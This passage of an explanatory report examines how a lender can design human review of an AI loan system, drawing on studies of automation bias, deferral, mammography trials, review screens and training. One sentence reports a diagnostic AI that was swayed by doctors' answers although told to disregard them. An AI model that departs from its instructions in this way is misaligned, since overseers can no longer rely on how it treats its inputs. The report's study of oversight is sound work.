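|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as at the lender. If the lender's officers would decide 92% of applications correctly on their own, the pattern suggests that they will make the results less accurate when an AI gets 96% right, but more accurate when it gets only 85% of self-employed applicants right.

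The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss in decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and tended to show a gain in creating content such as text or images (0.19), although that gain could have been due to chance. A loan decision is a choice between fixed options.

An update to the analysis does not support the idea that newer systems are easier to work with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with.

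Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' coding by hand. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen at one lender.

Individual experiments do find gains. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than the model did alone, and they improved even on questions it could not solve by itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, and a lender rarely learns whether the people it refuses would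 have repaid.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This is the update's most relevant finding for choosing what to review. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. But it fits the break-even rule, under which a reviewer helps most on the cases the AI handles badly.

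Another way to use both people and AI is to pool their separate judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and AI systems made different errors, which partly cancelled out. This supports getting two independent opinions in some cases. It is weaker evidence for asking one person to approve an AI system's answer, since the person's opinion may no longer be independent.

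### Letting the system pass on hard cases

The lender can pick out difficult cases by a rule, such as sending every self-employed applicant to an officer, or it can let the AI pick them. Under deferral, the AI passes on the cases it is likely to get wrong. It attaches a confidence score to each answer, decides the cases that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for when a person takes over at the limit of a system's competence. Handover is the least demanding of their three forms of effective oversight.

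Vara (2026), which makes breast-screening software, describes one such design. The AI clears scans that it confidently classes as normal and passes the difficult ones to a radiologist. A "safety net" also picks out scans that the AI confidently classes as cancer, so that saving time on normal scans does not lead to missed tumours.

Under the break-even rule, review reduces errors on a case if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). For reviewers who catch 30% of errors (*c*) and spoil 2% of right answers (*f*), that is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. The lender would send reviewers the cases in which the AI's confidence is below 93.75% and let the AI decide the rest. This works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, so that, for example, the AI is right in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence.

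Suppose the AI defers 1,500 applications, and these contain 240 of its 400 errors. About one in six deferred recommendations is then wrong, instead of one in 25, so reviewers see errors often enough to keep looking for them. If they correct and introduce errors at the same rates as before, they correct 72 and introduce 25, which leaves 353 in total.

Of those, 160 are in the 8,500 applications that nobody reviewed. Even perfect reviewers could not have corrected them, because the AI was confident in its wrong decisions and did not defer them to a person. Such errors arise when something goes wrong that the AI cannot detect. A forged payslip may look flawless, and a creditor's letter cannot lower the AI's confidence if the AI never receives it. If an update makes the AI read annual incomes as monthly ones, it may misjudge thousands of applicants without deferring any of them.

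A lender that relies on deferral therefore also needs to send some applications to a person regardless of the AI's confidence. Fixed rules can select applications with irregular incomes, very large loans or missing documents. Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence cases can show how often the AI is wrong in them, though estimating that rate properly is part of testing the oversight.

### Breast screening as a tested division of labour

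The best evidence for dividing work by risk comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or a procedure in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

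Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a procedure in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after a first reading without them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Among the first 80,000 women, the procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

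The full results appeared in January 2026. Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that a programme works better, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report these figures:

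| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the first row as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That overstates it. The difference was 82 cases against 93, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new procedure was at most 20% worse, and they did. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is unlikely to be chance. Together the results make a good case that Swedish radiologists could do a little over half the reading without missing more cancers.

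The trial's results do not show that low-scored scans can safely go unread. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 10. Reading only the scans that scored 10 would have missed the other 10% to 13%. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much that radiologist added.

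A Spanish trial went further by testing a strategy in which the AI alone cleared low-risk examinations. It compared this strategy with standard double reading in 31,301 women, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the new strategy, and that it detected 15% more cancers. It also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. Cancers that both strategies missed would come to light only later, so the two-year follow-up in Sweden is valuable. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

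The Swedish findings come from one country, one make of scanner, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. Lending also differs in a more basic way, because a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually and is entered in a register, while a wrongly refused applicant goes elsewhere. The lender can copy the division of labour, with a second officer for the riskiest cases and lighter checks for the rest, but it has to look for its mistakes rather than wait two years for them to appear.

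### Whether oversight must prove itself first

Few organisations run anything like the Swedish trial before they promise human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms acceptable. An agency can adopt a system without having to defend it, on the grounds that a person will check the output, and can then blame that person when the system fails.

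Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification, and could start using the system only after public review and approval.

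Before using the AI on live applications, the lender could have reviewers work through old ones with known answers. This would answer much of the objection that evidence about a particular review process can't exist before the process does. A harder objection is that an agency that lacks proof of effective oversight, and so keeps its unaided staff, may make more mistakes than one that uses the algorithm with a mediocre reviewer. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. His rule is therefore most persuasive where an algorithm's own record is poor or unknown. The rule also concerns governments, and a private lender has no public vote to seek, but the lender can still refuse to count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has evidence.

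People may also want a human decision for reasons other than error rates. Green cites the philosophical argument that justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Due process is another reason, because people need someone to whom they can put their side. Vaccaro and colleagues add that where rare errors are extremely harmful, as in bail decisions, it may be worth involving a person even if the AI is more accurate than the person, provided that the person prevents some of those errors.

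These are good reasons, but they support a different job from the one most reviewers have. An applicant gains no dignity from an officer who clicks "confirm" without reading the file, and a reviewer who is there to absorb blame, as a "liability sponge", adds no real accountability. Someone who hears the applicant's account and can change the outcome serves both purposes, and may also learn facts the AI never had. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) calls oversight important but unreliable and argues that its quality depends on relationships of this kind, including those between the people who use an AI system and the people their decisions affect.

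The lender can reasonably accept some extra errors to give applicants a fair hearing. But at a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 2%, reviewing every application adds 72 wrong decisions a month, and most applicants still get no hearing. Letting refused applicants ask for a hearing would probably help them more and take far less of the officers' time.

### The lender's clause

> The head of credit sorts applications by type and records who decides each type, and why. The AI decides alone only where the law allows it and tests on our own files show that review would do more harm than good, counting the applicant's losses as well as ours. A loan officer reviews the AI's recommendation where tests show that review reduces harm. Until we have tested a type, we do not count review as a safeguard for it. Officers also review every application on which the AI reports low confidence, every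 application with an irregular income, and a random sample of those the AI would otherwise decide alone. A loan officer decides without the AI when the AI cannot read important evidence or the decision depends on personal hardship. Any refused applicant may ask a loan officer to hear them and make a new decision. If we keep a reviewer for a reason other than accuracy, we record the reason and our estimate of the errors that the review adds. The head of credit sorts the applications again whenever the AI changes.

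## Arranging the review of a single case

Once the lender has decided which applications an officer reviews, it has to design the review screen. The lender chooses what the officer sees first, what evidence accompanies the AI's recommendation, what the officer must do before accepting it, and how much work it takes to disagree.

### What the reviewer sees first

In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation on opening the case. In judge-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the recommendation. The argument for judging first is that an early answer anchors the reviewer, as it did the pathologists. An officer who has just read "refuse" tends to look for reasons to refuse, but one who starts with the bank statements can form their own view and compare the recommendation with it.

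*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, fits this reasoning. Negative summaries shown first influenced people most. People who had already read the reviews themselves often did not change their opinion at all when they saw the summary.

Judge-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Its use against over-reliance on AI dates from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In that study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

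When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw everything immediately followed it 64% of the time, and people who had a forcing step followed it 48% of the time. Forcing raised the share of correct choices on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another. People did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit.

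Professionals behaved somewhat differently in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output first agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The judge-first group rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's output, revising 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI.

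On the findings with the most reliable answer key, judge-first readers were right more often than AI-first readers when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%), but less often when the AI was right (94% compared with 96%). The experiment was small, so these differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate the lender's problem. Catching 4 percentage points more of its 400 wrong recommendations would correct 16 errors, while wrongly overriding 2 points more of the 9,600 right ones would add 192. With these differences, judging first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases.

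In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 85% in AI-first review and 82% in judge-first review. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

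In the trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first did not always follow the procedure, so the lender's software would have to enforce the order. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI's output, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The lender should therefore keep the officer's judgement out of the AI's input.

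Judging first need not take much longer. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds an image in either order. The doctors took 688 seconds a case when they judged first, compared with 631 when they saw the AI's answer first. The 688 rose to 723 when Everett and colleagues left out doctors who had not followed the procedure. An increase of 9% to 15% would add 11 to 18 hours to 1,500 five-minute loan reviews. But these figures compare judge-first reviewers with AI-first reviewers who also examine the case. If the lender's officers currently click "confirm" without opening the file, judging first will add the whole reading time.

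### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a more severe test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each one. The researchers had set the AI's answers by hand so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. Participants knew only that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

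Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had predicted that judging first would help people override the AI's mistakes.

It did not. The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The order made no significant difference over the experiment as a whole. In the last block, the AI-first group was right 64.6% of the time and the judge-first group 52.1%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so these figures are also the rates at which participants caught its errors.

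The judge-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so participants could still classify the sounds, but they gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in those initial answers fell anyway, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgement rather than the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

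The 12.5-point gap in the last block is less certain than the overall decline. Each group had only 24 people, and each person heard ten recordings in that block. The significant result (p = 0.037) is that the gap between the groups varied over the four blocks, which does not show that judge-first review was worse in the last one. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% range for the final gap from about 27 points in favour of AI-first review to 2 points in favour of judge-first. Since the groups scored about the same overall, the judge-first group was probably slightly ahead earlier.

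In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the AI's errors. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may also have affected the results. Participants had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording. An AI that is wrong every time is also rare, though a faulty software update could make one wrong almost every time.

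*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similarly disappointing result from other researchers. In an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The results may differ because judging first protects mainly those who are sure of their answer. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The veterinary radiologists kept nearly all their first answers, while the people classifying heart sounds, who rated their own ability as middling, gave up many of theirs. If confidence explains the difference, judge-first review would help least with unfamiliar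 cases, where an officer is unsure and most needs protection.

Although people judged first in the heart-sound experiment, the harm occurred after the AI's answer appeared, when they could still revise their own. The lender could prevent such revisions by locking the officer's first judgement and passing disagreements to someone else. None of these experiments tested this arrangement. Whatever its effect on the catch rate, locking the first judgement also keeps officers in practice and gives the lender a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

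### Why an explanation can make matters worse

Most AI products put an explanation next to the recommendation. The lender's might read: "Refuse. The applicant has an unpaid debt of €1,200 and a high ratio of debt to income." This accurately explains why the AI recommended refusal, but it doesn't mention the creditor's letter, because the AI gave the letter no weight. An officer who reads it may feel they have checked the case when they have only checked that the AI had a reason.

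Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000 with advice from an AI. About half saw how much each feature of the car had counted towards the AI's answer, and these explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Seeing the AI as transparent was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more such switches. On balance, people who found the AI more transparent switched more often from right answers to wrong ones, and also from wrong answers to right ones.

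The researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire, so the links between these and people's behaviour are correlations. The explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, so any harm by this route was small in this experiment.

Explanations reduced over-reliance in some experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). The researchers gave 340 people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that chose the right exit 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

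The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where following the line was much easier than solving the maze. It made no difference in the small mazes, because people could solve those about as easily as they could check the line, and it had no clear effect in the medium ones. A written version of the route ("left, up, right...") did no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

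An explanation is therefore useful if checking it takes less effort than solving the case afresh and if it makes the AI's mistakes visible. The design of the mazes guaranteed that mistakes would be visible, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. Nobody can verify on a screen that an applicant will struggle to repay, so the lender should break the recommendation into facts an officer can verify, such as whether the applicant still owes €1,200, and put each one next to its evidence. If showing the credit record beside the creditor's letter shortens a check from three minutes to one, checking becomes worth the officer's own time, since it saves them 1.2 minutes on average.

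### Source links and displayed confidence

A link to the source document is useful only to people who open it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Links under the lender's recommendation could therefore reassure officers who haven't read the documents. Showing the relevant line of the document on the same screen would be safer, and would save the officer a search through the attachments.

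Even good links lead only to what the AI used. The creditor's letter would have no link, because the recommendation doesn't rest on it. The screen could also list the documents that the AI could not read or gave no weight. An officer might scan that list in half a minute, and those documents are where a person is most likely to know something that the AI does not.

Reading a displayed confidence level takes even less time, about a second. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. They did no better than participants who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure can also mislead if the system is less reliable than the figure implies. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that interfaces which overstate certainty can induce automation bias, and recommends calibrated probabilities in place of yes-or-no prompts.

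The veterinary experiment shows how strongly a yes-or-no prompt can affect people's judgments. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. AI-first readers reported 48% of the findings just above that line and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. For judge-first readers, the figures were 40% and 25%. A red "REFUSE" banner that appears at a risk score of 60 could similarly lead reviewers to treat two nearly identical applicants very differently.

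Sometimes it may be better to withhold the AI's recommendation. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, says the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described findings that people and AI worked best together when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain recommendations made clinicians perform worse. These findings matter for the lender because it sends officers the applications on which the AI reports low confidence. For those applications, the screen could state why the AI passed the case on ("income varies by more than half from month to month") and omit its low-confidence recommendation.

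### What the reviewer must do before accepting

A lender can require a written reason for each decision, on the theory that people think harder when they must justify themselves. The 2000 experiment in which accountability for accuracy reduced both kinds of error gives this some indirect support. *Who Goes First?* proposes that radiologists write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, but does not test the idea.

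Requiring a reason only from officers who disagree with the recommendation makes agreeing the easy option. It would be fairer to require a reason either way. Officers should give their reason before reading the recommendation, because a reason written afterwards may just paraphrase it. In Anthropic's trial, most of the professionals justified their choices with the agent's own arguments.

Asking officers to record a fact instead of an opinion would also help. "Application does not meet affordability criteria" fits any refusal, so an officer can paste it into a hundred files. To write "Disposable income €410 a month; decided on the March bank statement", the officer must have taken in the evidence, which a log of opened documents cannot show. At 30 seconds each, such entries would add 12.5 hours to 1,500 reviews. They are a plausible remedy for officers opening documents without absorbing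 them, and the lender could test them on old files.

A compulsory pause is simpler than a recorded judgement, and in the meal experiment a 30-second wait worked about as well. It would take the same 12.5 hours. However, an officer with a long queue will probably learn to spend the wait on something else, and the experiment's 13 short questions were too few to show whether that happens.

### How easy it is to disagree

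On many screens, accepting the AI's recommendation takes one click, while disagreeing opens a form. An officer who has found an error must decide whether correcting it is worth the extra work. The remedy is to make accepting and disagreeing take the same number of steps. The lender should still record each disagreement. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* lists such recording among the common features of designs that researchers have tested with pathologists.

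But if disagreeing is too easy, officers may overturn more of the AI's correct recommendations. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview about lending, recommends that the algorithm anchor routine decisions while people use their judgement within defined protocols that others can audit. It describes this balance as "not shared authority or constant skepticism". A lender could apply this by listing the accepted grounds for disagreement, such as a document the AI did not read. The list would discourage officers from acting on hunches, but also from raising sound objections that aren't on it.

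An independent second reader deals with the problem more directly, because disagreeing with the AI creates no extra work for the first officer. The lender should automatically send each disagreement to a second officer, who decides the case from the file without seeing either answer. Reviewers may not ask for a second opinion themselves. When the veterinary radiologists saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's output first wanted a colleague's opinion only 11% of the time, and those who made their own judgment first wanted one 6% of the time.

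The AI's recommendations are wrong for 240 of the 1,500 applications it defers. If officers working alone decide 85% of these applications correctly, whether or not the AI is right, the first officer will disagree with 204 of the wrong recommendations and 189 of the 1,260 right ones. A second officer reads those 393 files and decides 15% of them, or 59, wrongly. Another 36 errors remain because the first officer made the same mistake as the AI, which brings the total to 95. If officers instead saw the recommendation first, corrected 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturned 2% of its right answers, 193 errors would remain. At five minutes a file, the second readings take about 33 hours, on top of 125 hours for the first readings.

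That is close to the best case, because it assumes the two officers and the AI make their mistakes independently. A convincing forged payslip may fool all three, and an application that is hard for one officer is usually hard for another. The more their errors overlap, the less the second reading achieves. Officers who discuss the case are even less independent. The lender saves time by treating agreement as final, so it also needs to check a sample of the agreed cases.

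### One loan screen, before and after

In the earlier example, a creditor's letter contradicts the applicant's credit record. The lender's original screen shows a red banner that reads "REFUSE: 94% confident", above a paragraph of explanation and a link to a 60-page file. A large button confirms the refusal, and a small one opens an override form that requires a written justification, so the reviewer's quickest option is to confirm the mistaken refusal.

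The new screen shows the evidence first. The entry in the credit record appears next to the creditor's letter, with a mark showing that they conflict, and there is a short list of the documents the AI did not use. The officer enters the applicant's disposable income, chooses "approve" or "refuse", names the deciding document and submits the answer, which the software locks. The lender writes to the applicant if the officer and the AI agree, and sends the file to a second officer if they disagree.

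| Change to the screen | Support |
|---|---|
| The officer judges before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed. It reduced agreement with wrong advice in the meal and X-ray experiments, but did not help with heart sounds |
| The software locks the officer's answer | Plausible. It prevents the switching that did the harm in the heart-sound experiment |
| Conflicting documents appear side by side | Experimental support from mazes, where easier checking reduced over-reliance; loan files may differ |
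| The paragraph of explanation goes | Some experimental support. Written explanations did not help in the mazes, and explanations may raise trust |
| The confidence figure and banner go | Some experimental support. The figure did not help with meals, and a flag swayed the X-ray readers |
| A list shows what the AI did not use | Plausible |
| The officer enters a figure and names a document | Plausible, with indirect support from research on accountability |
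| Agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort | Plausible |
| A second officer settles disagreements | Plausible. The benefit depends on how independent the two officers' errors are |

The changes with experimental support were tested on tasks unlike lending, and none of the experiments combined them all. The lender should therefore test both screens on old applications before it relies on the new one. If officers make fewer errors when the recommendation is visible from the start, the lender should show it first and keep the side-by-side evidence.

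### The lender's clause

Before the system shows the AI's recommendation, the reviewing officer reads the evidence and records a decision, the applicant's disposable income, and the document that decided the case. The system locks this record and does not pass it to the AI. The screen shows conflicting documents side by side and lists any document the AI did not use. It shows an explanation or a confidence figure only if officers make fewer harmful errors with it in tests on our own files. Agreeing with the AI takes as many steps as disagreeing. When the officer and the AI disagree, a second officer who has seen neither answer decides from the file. Before we use this arrangement, we test it on old applications against one in which the officer sees the AI's recommendation first. We repeat the test whenever the AI or the screen changes, and we keep whichever arrangement does less harm.

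## Training, time and authority for reviewers

A good review screen is little help to an officer who has never seen the AI fail, has 40 seconds for each file, or expects trouble for disagreeing with it. Researchers have tested training in experiments, but much of the evidence on time and authority comes from leaked documents, court filings and an accident investigation. These sources show how review fails but not how often.

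### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

In GOVERN 2.2, NIST recommends that organisations train their staff but doesn't specify how. The obvious method is to explain automation bias, which cut commission errors by about a third in Skitka's flight simulation but didn't change omission errors.

People can learn more from experiencing an aid's failure than from being warned about it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students on the spacecraft life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues also used. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told them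 which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later on, only 22% of the warning-only group missed it, compared with 18% of the other group, apparently because the first miss had taught them something they hadn't learned from the warning.

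The lesson did not extend to the aid's other function, diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with nearly equal proportions in both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite training. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn that one function is unreliable but keep trusting the others.

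An officer at the lender who has practised on wrongful refusals may therefore still miss a false payslip when no fraud warning appears. The training has to include both kinds of failure.

The evidence on training for current AI systems is thinner. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial in which doctors who had received AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. The advice contained errors for only one of the two groups. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%. Both groups had the training, so the trial shows that a lot of over-reliance remains after training, but not how much the training prevented. AI-Rx's conclusion that education cannot solve the problem therefore goes too far.

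People may also need someone to tell them when the AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them. The study recommends combining coursework on AI's limitations with practice on cases.

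Feedback has limits too. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people learned immediately how well they had done with an automated aid, but their trust did not follow changes in the aid's reliability. The lender should therefore tell officers directly when an update changes the AI's error rate, and show them examples of the new errors.

A practical course might consist of 40 old applications with known answers. The AI would give a wrong recommendation in four and fail to raise a warning in another four, and the officer would learn the right answer after each application. At five minutes each, the course would take a little over three hours. Officers who expect one application in five to be wrong may start overturning sound recommendations, so the trainer should explain that the AI fails far less often in real work.

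### Enough time to read the file

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PxDx software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the treatment. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs off on the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50.

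A patient in the report had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors who signed the denials would have heard about few of their mistakes.

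Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. The company says the review covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care. It also says that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims and that most affected patients pay nothing extra. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a class action, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

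No court has decided who is right. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their health plans entitling them to the money. But the judge let some of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, Cigna's policies indicated that a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary, and the court held that Cigna could not reasonably interpret this as permission to use an algorithm. A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived. In August 2026 both sides proposed taking until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The court had earlier scheduled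 a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

The Cigna case is poor evidence about automation bias, since nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. But it does show that a required signature guarantees little unless time for the review is also required.

For the lender, the sum is easy. Suppose an officer has 120 hours a month for reviewing, after leave, training and meetings:

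| Time for each application | Hours a month for 10,000 applications | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | 1, for half a day |
| 3 minutes | 500 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 7 |

A lender with too few officers to review every application properly should review fewer applications. If the lender employs only two officers, for example, they have 86 seconds for each file. They could instead spend five minutes on each of the 1,500 applications that the AI defers and provide second readings where they disagree with it. This would take about 158 hours and leave 82 hours for random samples and hearings.

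A time limit based on the average review can also be too short for the cases that need the most time. Suppose that agreeing with the AI takes two minutes, but disagreeing takes 20 because the officer has to phone an employer. If officers disagree in 5% of cases, the average is 2.9 minutes. A three-minute limit on every file would be above that average but would prevent nearly every disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

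### Targets that punish disagreement

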